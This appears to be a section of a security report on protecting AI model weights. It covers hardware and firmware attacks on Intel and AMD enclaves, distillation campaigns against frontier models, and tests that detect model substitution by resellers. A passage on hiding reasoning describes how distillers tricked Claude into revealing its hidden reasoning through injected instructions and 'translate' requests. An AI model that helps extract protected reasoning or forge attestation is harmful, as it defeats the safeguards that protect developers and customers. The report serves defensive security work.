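| Battering RAM | Physical, DDR4 | Under $50 | Read and changed SGX memory, and forged AMD attestation | Needs redesigned memory encryption |
| TEE.fail | Physical, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, and forged Intel attestation | None for existing processors |
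| DDRop | Physical, DDR5 | $159 in parts | Read and changed Intel TDX memory, and forged its attestation | An optional Intel mode blocks part of it |
| Fabricked | Software | None | Read and changed AMD SEV-SNP memory, and forged its attestation | Firmware from late 2025 |
| Staleus | Software | None | Read and changed SEV-SNP memory | Firmware |
| Mior | Software, including the BIOS | A plug-in card | Read and changed SEV-SNP memory, and forged its attestation | Firmware from August 2026, with more due in December |
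| SKYFALL | Software | None | Read data from SEV-SNP enclaves | Microcode from August 2026, with firmware due in November |

### Learning a secret without decrypting it

An *interposer* is a small board that sits between a server's memory module and its slot and lets an attacker observe what the processor reads and writes. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the attacker should learn almost nothing.

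However, the memory encryption in these server processors is *deterministic*, so writing the same value to the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted result. Suppose a program works through a secret key one bit at a time and keeps the current bit in one place. An eavesdropper might see, for example, 9f, 4c, 4c, 9f. They can't decrypt either value, but if they work out that 9f stands for 1, they can read the key as 1, 0, 0, 1. If the processor mixed a different number into every write, the same bit would look different each time.

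In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited this weakness on current servers. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of it as a three-minute attack. The equipment is within the budget of RAND's weakest attacker, an amateur with $1,000, although an amateur would not normally have access to the server.

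On an Intel machine that passed as fully up to date, the researchers extracted the key that the processor uses to certify its attestation keys. They could then sign any report on any computer, without an enclave. If someone sent a forged report to the hospital company's key server, the server would find a valid certificate chain to Intel and the expected measurement, then send the key for the weights to an ordinary machine.

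Chuang and colleagues also used evidence from a GPU in a different computer to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running programs, including a chat interface for a language model, without enclave protection. Having the virtual machine check its own GPU doesn't prevent this, because the result reaches the key server only through the processor's evidence, which the attacker can forge. Unlike the Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, this attack didn't break into the GPU itself.

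On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's *ciphertext hiding* feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory, but it did not prevent this because the interposer reads that memory from the hardware.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Intel indicated to the researchers that it can't change the encryption through *microcode*, the updatable instructions inside a processor, so owners can't patch the weakness.

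### Old data that passes for new

The encryption also lacks *freshness*, a guarantee that the processor reads back the latest value it wrote. Suppose a program writes "debugging off" over "debugging on". If an attacker stops that write from reaching memory, the old value still decrypts correctly, so the processor continues with debugging on.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that makes writes disappear in this way. It costs $159 in parts, not counting research and assembly. Someone has to visit the server once to install it, but the rest of the attack runs in software and doesn't require a bug in the victim's virtual machine.

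The most serious results were on Intel TDX. The researchers suppressed writes that should have cleared a protected table, so entries they had chosen stayed in the table. These entries let a virtual machine they controlled reach any part of the server's memory.

The attackers could switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory in readable form. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97 percent of the time. Afterwards the attackers restored the original data, and the victim's attestation looked normal. The hospital company's key server checks for debug mode before it releases the key, but an attacker can turn debug mode on after that check.

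They could also start a malicious virtual machine and replace its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. An attacker who did this with the hospital company's measurement could obtain the key to the weights without accessing the company's virtual machine.

Intel's optional mode with stronger integrity checks would have stopped the researchers from switching on debugging in someone else's virtual machine, but not from forging the measurement of their own. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop also works against Intel's server version of SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, though the forged attestation was on TDX.

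Chuang and colleagues point out that Intel's older SGX design for PCs had stronger memory protection but covered only 512 MB. The server version covers up to 1 TB. The hospital company's 140 GB model would need more than 250 times the old limit.

Ensuring freshness at that scale takes a lot of storage and processing because the processor has to track the latest version of each piece of memory. If it kept an 8-byte version number for every 64 bytes, a terabyte of memory would need 125 GB of version numbers. The processor would also have to protect those numbers from tampering and check them while moving hundreds of gigabytes a second.

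Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, exploited the same weaknesses on DDR4 memory. WireTap relied on deterministic encryption to extract a key, while Battering RAM could read and write SGX memory (Keysight, 2025). Battering RAM redirected one memory address to another's contents, which is impractical on DDR5. Its researchers said that defending against it would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption (The Hacker News, 2025). DDRop exploits the same lack of freshness, so defending against it would probably require such a redesign too.

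### Breaking an enclave with software alone

AMD's server processors contain a security co-processor that sets up enclaves and signs their attestation reports. When the server starts, the co-processor also fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. This table stops the hypervisor from changing an enclave's memory.

The co-processor's writes cross the chip's internal network, which AMD calls the Infinity Fabric. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* points out that the hypervisor and the BIOS (the software that starts the computer) can both change that network's settings, even though AMD's security model assumes that both may be hostile. The co-processor's writes can therefore go to the wrong place even when it carries out every step correctly.

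Mior, developed by a team at ETH Zurich, is the latest attack of this kind. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how the team redirected the co-processor's reads and writes to a graphics card during start-up. The start-up checks passed, but part of the real table was never filled in. The system lacked *sound initialisation*, the assurance that protections are in place before any enclave starts.

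The team could then read and write the memory of a confidential virtual machine by turning on debugging, which had been disabled. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, so the signed report misidentified it. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding on.

An attacker using Mior needs control of the BIOS as well as the hypervisor, and a suitable plug-in card. The researchers tested it on one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135, and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors may be affected.

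Several related attacks came before it. *RMPocalypse*, in October 2025, also corrupted the ownership table during start-up and affected all AMD processors that support SEV-SNP, according to its researchers. Fabricked prevented the co-processor's writes from reaching memory. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* says Fabricked gave a malicious host full read and write access. BreakFAST redirected the co-processor's writes to other parts of the chip.

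*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the co-processor work from old data. Processor cores keep recent data in *caches*, small and fast stores close to the core, so the copy in main memory can be out of date for a while. The co-processor normally checks the caches before it relies on main memory, but the researchers found a setting that lets the hypervisor turn this check off. They used this to enable debugging in a victim's virtual machine. The attack succeeded every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors they tested, and needed neither physical access nor particular software in the victim's virtual machine.

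AMD can fix these flaws because they come from settings and firmware. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes for its main server processors with release dates in late November and December 2025, roughly four months before the notice appeared. AMD told the Staleus researchers that their attack was within its threat model and issued an advisory. A June list from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), includes the flaw behind Staleus and recommends updated firmware.

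Mior became public before all its fixes were ready. AMD lists one firmware update from 12 August and planned to give server makers another in December, which customers then have to wait for the server makers to pass on. The fix for Fabricked doesn't stop Mior, which uses a separate flaw. The ETH Zurich researchers argue that the Infinity Fabric has too many interacting settings for anyone to test exhaustively, so Mior may not be the last attack of this kind.

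### Data left behind in the cache

A team from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed SKYFALL in the same week as Mior. It exploits a failure to clear the cache. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, the processor has already loaded some of that machine's saved state. The data stays in the cache, where the hypervisor can read it.

The attack exploits a shortcut in AMD processors. The processor uses a short hash of an address to predict where its data is in the cache, and different addresses can have the same hash. *SKYFALL* explains that an attacker can choose an address whose hash matches that of protected data, so the processor briefly works with the wrong data before it detects the mistake. The attacker then recovers the protected data from small differences in timing. AMD's 2025 fixes for similar attacks left gaps.

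The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. They made this easier by changing the machine's operating system to pause while the key was in the processor. They say a real attacker could instead use a known technique to advance the virtual machine in small steps until it reached that point. The hospital company's 32-byte weight key would be an obvious target, since the virtual machine must use it to decrypt the weights.

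AMD lists microcode for SKYFALL from 12 August and planned to send firmware to server makers in November. Unlike Mior, SKYFALL only reads data, so it can't directly forge a report. But a stolen weight key is enough to decrypt any copy of the weights that the attacker gets from the provider's disks.

The hospital company can't avoid this class of problem by choosing Intel. Staleus doesn't apply to Intel's TDX, which has no comparable co-processor at its core, but *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in the TDX software in November. Intel and AMD together disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities that month, and some fixes were still pending.

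### What the chipmakers say they protect against

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results of TEE.fail. Intel said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason.

There are sensible reasons for this limit. Anyone who can open a server has many ways to attack it, and full protection would make large enclaves slower or more expensive. Data centres already have guards, locks and cameras. A physical attacker also has to visit a machine, while someone with a software exploit can attack thousands of machines remotely.

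The researchers reply that customers buy confidential computing to protect their data from the operator, who has physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues say a dishonest technician or contractor could install an interposer during one brief visit. Someone could also plant one during a server's delivery, and a government could order the provider to allow access.

The researchers are right that descriptions of enclaves can mislead. If a provider says that its customers "don't have to trust the cloud", most won't realise that they still have to trust everyone with physical access to the servers. But an enclave with current firmware can still keep out remote intruders and administrators who never go near the server, and these people probably far outnumber those who can open the machine.

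Physical attacks can spread beyond the machine attacked, because someone who extracts an Intel attestation key from one machine can sign reports for software running on any other. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home, and use the key against every customer who accepts evidence from any genuine Intel processor. The attacker would need to visit the victim's building only if the customer checks which processor signed the evidence.

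A maker may still fix a flaw that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another attack that needs physical access and could let an attacker run their own code on the security co-processor. AMD said the attack fell outside its threat model but fixed the flaw anyway, as an extra layer of defence. It could do that through firmware, whereas TEE.fail exploits the design of the memory encryption.

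### Three places to run the same enclave

How much the physical attacks matter depends on who has custody of the machine.

In a laboratory's own guarded data centre, the chipmakers' assumptions are reasonable. The enclave's main purpose there is to stop an intruder with stolen administrator rights from copying the weights, and that intruder can't insert an interposer remotely. The laboratory can also require two people for any work on an open server and install firmware updates as soon as they arrive.

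But RAND's experts thought a crime syndicate could probably bribe a technician, and an attacker who did so might get past both the locks and the enclave. Hardware could also arrive with an interposer already inside. A laboratory that expects state attackers therefore needs to track its servers from the factory onwards and inspect them on delivery.

The hospital company rents its machines, so it can't do most of this itself. If the provider keeps its firmware up to date, the enclave should keep out the provider's remote administrators and hackers who have taken over its management system, at least until someone finds another flaw. The enclave doesn't protect against the provider as an organisation, because the provider decides who may open the servers.

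The company should tell the hospitals that the cloud provider could read their letters only by tampering with the hardware or exploiting an unpatched flaw. Promising that the provider cannot read them would be too strong. A large provider has good commercial reasons not to tamper with its customers' machines, but relying on those reasons still means trusting the provider.

The hardest case is a distributed network of strangers' computers. Some blockchain networks accept any machine, anywhere, that passes attestation. The host owns the server, can take it apart in private, and may gain financially from breaking it. Chipmakers' assurances offer little here if they exclude physical attacks.

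Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator on BuilderNet, a network in the Ethereum ecosystem, could extract the network's secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection. BuilderNet uses Intel TDX and handles millions of dollars in value each month.

Secret Network, which runs private contracts on a blockchain, was even weaker because every validating machine held the same master key. The researchers extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to get the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network. They did not need the processor's attestation key, so better protection of that key alone would not have stopped them.

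Suppose a network like this has 1,000 hosts, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking its own enclave. If the hosts act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. With a shared master key, a single success exposes everyone's data. If each host held only its own key, the expected loss would be one host's share.

A developer could reasonably use such a network for an open model and public data, but it isn't suitable for private weights or patient letters, regardless of the attestation result.

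### What a buyer should require

The contract has to cover physical custody of the servers. The hospital company should ask who can open them, whether anyone can do so alone, what records the provider keeps, and how the provider checks new or repaired machines for added hardware. An independent auditor can verify most of the answers. If the company rents TDX machines, it should also ask for Intel's stronger integrity mode, which blocks part of DDRop.

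The contract should also set a deadline for firmware updates. AMD's notice on Fabricked lists the minimum version that must appear in the attestation evidence for each main server processor family. After the deadline, the key server can refuse anything older. Because an AMD chip's signing key depends on its firmware version, a machine with old firmware should not be able to pass as an updated one, even if an attacker can forge its measurement.

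Strict enforcement can take the service offline if the provider is late with updates. The company can reduce that risk by renting from two providers or keeping some machines updated ahead of the rest. It also needs a plan for flaws like Mior that become public before every fix is available. It might stop sending new keys to the affected processors, or move the most sensitive letters to other machines for a few weeks.

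Evidence of location is necessary because a genuine processor may be in an attacker's building, whether the attacker bought it or diverted a connection to it. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adding checks that a machine is in a known cloud, or accepting only listed processors. If the hospital company's key server accepts only listed chips, an attacker can't use a key extracted from a second-hand server, but could still use one extracted from a listed machine.

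Finally, no single secret should unlock everything. The company should give each hospital's letters their own keys and replace those keys often, so that one broken enclave exposes only the letters passing through it. It should send hospital adapters only to the machines that serve those hospitals.

The main weights are harder to divide. If 100 servers each hold the whole model, an attacker needs to break only one of them, even if each server has a different key. The company can still limit how many machines hold the full weights and keep its most valuable models out of buildings it has not inspected.

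## Limiting the copying of a model through its interface

Enclaves and egress limits protect the file that holds the weights, but they don't stop distillation, because a rival can buy access like any other customer and train a model on the answers. *Parameter extraction* is a separate attack that uses the model's outputs to calculate some of its weights.

### Calculating a layer from its scores

In the best-known extraction from a commercial model, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in fees (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

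A language model's final layer computes a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying a list of internal numbers by weights and adding the results. This leaves a pattern in the scores that can reveal the weights. In a model with only one internal number and three tokens, one prompt might produce the scores 2, 4 and 6, and another 5, 10 and 15. The ratio is 1:2:3 both times, so an attacker who sees the scores learns the layer's three weights, apart from their overall scale. Real models have thousands of internal numbers, so the attacker needs thousands of score lists and some linear algebra, and a similar ambiguity remains in the result.

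OpenAI's interface reported probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let users add a bonus to any token's score to steer the output. The researchers gave a large bonus to a few tokens at a time, which pushed them into the reported group, and then subtracted the bonus to find their original scores. They estimated that extracting the final layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

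OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. A provider can block this trick by ignoring the bonus when it reports probabilities, or by not reporting probabilities at all. The second option also takes information away from honest users, such as a hospital that might want the probabilities so that it can flag doses the model was unsure about.

The method copies only the final layer, because the earlier layers do more than multiply and add. The final layer can't do a task like writing a summary on its own, so developers have more reason to worry about distillation than about this method.

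### Training on another model's answers

Suppose a rival wants to copy the hospital company's model. The rival invents 100,000 patient letters, has the model summarize them, discards the bad summaries, and fine-tunes an open model on the rest. The rival doesn't need to know how the company trained its model.

Answers that include the model's reasoning are more useful for training a copy. From "Reduce the dose to 5 mg", the copy learns about one patient, but the reasoning about that patient's kidney results could help it with many others. Probabilities also help, because they show which other answers the model might have given.

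Distillation is also a normal way to make a cheaper model. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used its R1 model to write about 800,000 worked solutions, then trained much smaller open models on them by ordinary fine-tuning (TheSequence, 2026, *The Trace Is the Teacher*). Nobody objected, because DeepSeek owned R1. The current dispute is about companies that distill someone else's model against its terms of use.

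### The accusations against six Chinese companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported a total of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Lawfare, Google cited an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini.

The US government followed with a much broader warning on 8 September. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, had collected billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They mostly wanted the models' abilities in reasoning, coding and acting as agents. The agencies consider distillation the core of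 these companies' model development.

The companies allegedly spread their requests across official interfaces, cloud providers and resellers. Many went through *transfer stations*, grey-market services that hide where a request comes from. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions that their employers had bought in bulk. If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

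Some dates in the warning don't fit together. The agencies say DeepSeek used the listed models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, a month before the oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that September, after the stated period. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but they didn't say so. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies also gave no direct evidence for their view that the Chinese government probably knew.

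Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for three companies. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about one per account every 100 seconds. Anthropic says it applied the same "high confidence" standard to every campaign it attributed, but outsiders can't check who controlled the accounts.

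DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September warning, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

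In July, after a White House official accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, Moonshot employee Randy Xia pointed out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. This is a good argument against K3 being simply a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule out a last round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers, since a campaign as large as Alibaba's could collect 800,000 of them in under seven hours. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some praised K3's own technical innovations, but they said this before the September publications.

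### Identity checks and usage caps

There are few public measurements of how well any defence works. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as services and found that researchers tested defences on live services at less than half the rate at which they tested attacks. Most of the evidence therefore comes from what attackers did after a provider tried a defence.

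Identity checks are meant to stop one organisation from opening thousands of accounts, but an industry now helps people evade them, partly because ordinary Chinese users also want access to American models. Lawfare describes suppliers who provide foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents. If those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the checks in person. Some resellers also save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them, so a distiller can get data without opening any accounts. Strict checks also exclude honest people who have no accepted document or don't want to hand one over.

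A usage cap limits each account but not the number of accounts. Suppose a provider allows one million tokens a day, and a rival wants 800,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. With one account, this would take 4,000 days, or about 11 years. With 10,000 accounts, the rival could collect 10 billion tokens a day and finish in under ten hours. Cutting the cap to 100,000 tokens would extend this to only four days, and it would make the service useless to programmers whose agents use that much in a morning.

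Caps work much better when accounts are hard to get. The hospital company sells only to hospitals, so it can check each customer in person and set the cap just above normal use. A thief who stole the key of a hospital that sends 500 letters a day would need about 200 days to collect 100,000 summaries, even if the hospital used none of the cap itself.

### Finding accounts that work together

A provider can look for links between accounts. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than expected for their price. Similar payment details and coordinated timing are other signs. The agencies also want providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, because each one sees only part of a campaign.

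Banning linked accounts disrupts a copying campaign but may not end it. When Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Detection also flags legitimate customers. Suppose a provider has a million legitimate business accounts and 3,500 fraudulent ones used for distillation. A detector that catches 90 percent of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the legitimate ones would flag 3,150 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 legitimate ones, so about three quarters of the flagged accounts would be legitimate.

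Those errors matter more if the provider follows another of the agencies' recommendations and secretly gives suspected distillers slightly worse answers, for example by reducing the depth of the model's reasoning or varying its style. The provider keeps this secret because a distiller who knew about the change could switch accounts. SecureWorld notes that honest heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers too. The risk of giving an honest customer worse answers is unacceptable for patient letters, so the hospital company should phone a customer whose usage looks odd or suspend the account openly.

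Restricting who can use a model has the best record of any control, but it is also the most expensive. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. This is the expected result if restricted access works, but Anthropic would also have seen no attempts if a campaign had gone undetected. A developer that restricted all its models this way would lose most of its customers.

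### Hiding the reasoning

Developers used to show a model's full reasoning. Many now show only a summary, partly to make copying harder, as Wildeford explains in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. As a result, honest users lose a way to find out why an answer went wrong.

The full reasoning may still leave the provider's servers in encrypted form. The customer's software stores the encrypted block and sends it back with the next message so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. In August 2026, researchers led by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen showed how to read these blocks without breaking the encryption. Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* explains that, at most providers, a block from one conversation also worked in another. The researchers gave a strong model's block to a weaker model from the same company and got the weaker model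 to repeat the contents. According to The Stack, the research suggested that Moonshot may also have found a way to access hidden reasoning, and it implicated Z.AI's GLM-5.2 as well.

A similar problem appeared at OpenAI in October. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported that the security company Xint had found a flaw in *compaction*, the process that condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

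Fixing this class of flaw means tying each block to the customer, conversation and model that produced it, and rejecting it anywhere else. The same rule has to cover condensed conversations. With this fix, a customer who changes models mid-conversation would lose the earlier reasoning and might have to pay for it again.

Even with that fix, an attacker can ask the model to write out its reasoning. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude do this before answering. Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. A third tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Anthropic says the vast majority failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Even a 99.9 percent failure rate would have left it with about 12 working techniques.

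### A distilled model compared with a stolen one

| | Stolen weights | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Everything the original can do | Mainly what the collected answers demonstrate |
| What the copier still needs | Enough hardware to run the model | A base model, engineers and computing power for training |
| Safeguards | The thief can drop outside filters and train away refusals | The original's safeguards don't carry over |
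| Keeping up with new versions | Requires another theft | Requires more questions |

Anthropic argues that distillers gain a great deal. In its own research, distillation significantly improved reasoning, coding and performance on agentic tasks, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The distilled models also got better at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking, even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic's report gives no scores, and the company competes with those it accuses, so its claim needs independent testing.

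The savings from distillation could be large. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, at $10 per million tokens, the total cost would be about $3 million. Wildeford cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. But comparing these figures overstates the savings, because the $3 million covers only the answers, and Alibaba also had to build a base model good enough to learn from them.

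Others think distillation keeps the copier behind the original developer. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of SapienX, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that distillation transfers selected abilities and doesn't make a developer independent of frontier AI. The White House has been somewhat ambiguous about how good the copies are. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said only that they "appear to match" American models.

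Koverko's argument seems right for a company that only distils. It is weaker for one that also does good research, because distillation frees its chips and engineers for new ideas. Nobody outside these companies can say how much Claude's answers improved Qwen or Kimi.

For the original developer, theft of the weights would still be a worse loss than distillation, since the thief gets the complete model at once. Toner (2026) warned a US Senate committee in April that some measures against distillation could backfire by making American companies less competitive or drawing resources away from other threats, such as intrusions and insiders. She preferred measures that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse. The hospital company could choose its own security spending the same way. Monitoring for unusual use of a customer's key, for example, would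 reveal both a distiller and a thief who is running up the hospital's bill.

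## Proving to customers and auditors which model ran

A hospital that sends a patient letter to a hosted model to be summarized gets back only text, so it can't tell whether the summary came from the model it pays for, a smaller one, or a quantized copy. Providers have a financial motive to substitute a cheaper model. Suppose serving the hospital costs $1 million a year, and a cheaper model costs a tenth as much to run. Moving 5 percent of the letters to the cheaper model would save $45,000 a year, and the hospital probably wouldn't notice that one summary in twenty was slightly worse.

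Providers sometimes switch models for innocent reasons. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may send requests to another version when the usual one is overloaded. Even then, the hospital gets summaries from a model that nobody there has tested.

### Substitution in practice

Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit of nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the outputs differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had released.

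Resellers are a bigger worry. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without saying where they get it, and found 187 academic papers that had used them. The researchers tested 24 endpoints at three of these services by *fingerprinting*, which compares a model's answers to set questions with the answers of known models. Eleven failed. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 gave answers closer to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On test endpoints the researchers built, the method wrongly flagged those serving the advertised model 3 percent of the time, so false alarms alone can't explain eleven failures.

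Their most alarming result is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82 percent of medical exam questions right through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers. But its fingerprint matched at all three resellers, so they may have run the right model and changed something else, such as its settings, which would still give the hospital bad answers.

In November 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues published *What the Middleman Delivers*, which reports tests of 20 *relays*, services that pass requests on to a model's developer or claim to. They compared the relays' answers for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with those from the official services. They flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The sample wasn't random, and the gap between the two groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). But some individual relays'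 results differed greatly from the official ones. One relay's "Claude Opus 5" got 41 percent of the questions right, while the official model got them all right.

Five relays also reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. At one relay, account balances showed that customers paid for the extra tokens. The charges matched the reported usage at the listed price, so a customer who checked only the invoice would have found nothing wrong.

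### How many tests it takes to catch a cheat

Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for a random 5 percent of requests, and the hospital has a test that always recognises a substituted answer. Each test request has a 95 percent chance of reaching the genuine model. The chance that 59 requests all do so is 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent, so 59 tests give the hospital a 95 percent chance of catching at least one substitution. If the provider uses the cheaper model for only 1 percent of requests, the hospital needs 299 tests for the same chance.

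Real tests can miss substitutions because two models often give equally plausible answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It adjusts the scores for the provider's likely settings and counts the answers that are still surprising. If 5 percent of 200 requests were substituted, a perfect test would almost never fail to detect it. API-TAIL's chance of detecting it ranged from 0 to 96 percent, depending on the substitute and the type of request. In one setting, it nearly always missed an earlier version of the same model, even at 25 percent substitution.

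An API-TAIL audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes of GPU time, but the auditor needs the advertised model's weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for closed models. The auditor asks simple questions such as "pick a number at random" and compares the pattern of answers with the pattern from the developer's own service. This works because models pick some numbers more often than others. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. In tests with 16 models, the method usually detected a complete replacement, but a change in settings could make it flag a genuine model.

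Substitution is especially hard to detect when the replacement is a quantized copy or close relative of the original model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four models' text from that of their quantized copies, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna replaced its larger relative Astra in some of the answers. Their test detected the substitution only 4 percent of the time when Luna gave a quarter of the answers, and 78 percent of the time when it gave half.

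A dishonest provider can also recognise common test questions and send those to the genuine model, so the hospital should disguise its tests as ordinary letters and spread them over weeks.

The hospital's testing also has to allow for false alarms. If a test wrongly fails an honest provider 5 percent of the time and the hospital runs it monthly, the provider has a 46 percent chance of failing at least once in a year. Requiring a second failure with fresh questions would cut the monthly risk to 0.25 percent, if the two results are independent. Results also change over time. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days, seven had gained or lost a flag.

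### Proof from hardware or mathematics

Enclave attestation can cover every request if the enclave records the hash of the weights it loads. A customer's software, for example at a hospital, then compares that hash with a published value.

The hospital can compute the expected hash of an open model from the public files, but the provider supplies the hash for a closed model. In the closed case, a match shows that the hospital is getting the same file as other customers, or the same file that an auditor tested, but not that the file is the model the provider advertised.

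The overhead is fairly small. With an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, Cai and colleagues measured a 15.4 percent loss of output with one request and 2.9 percent with 64 simultaneous requests. The lower figure is within the range NVIDIA reported for a 397-billion-parameter model. The weak point is that a provider with its own servers is best placed to forge the evidence by tampering with the hardware.

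A *cryptographic proof of inference* shows which model produced an answer without relying on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the answer came from those weights and that prompt. Anyone can check the proof with much less work than running the model, and the chance of a false proof passing is negligible. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the checker also learns nothing about the weights.

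Producing the proof is slow, though it has become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an older system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) proved a 32-billion-parameter model's work at 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token, which is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because of a better GPU. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take roughly 15 to 24 seconds. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, which makes them less suitable for secret weights. FlashProve hides the weights and has proved a much larger model at a similar speed, though that model is a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

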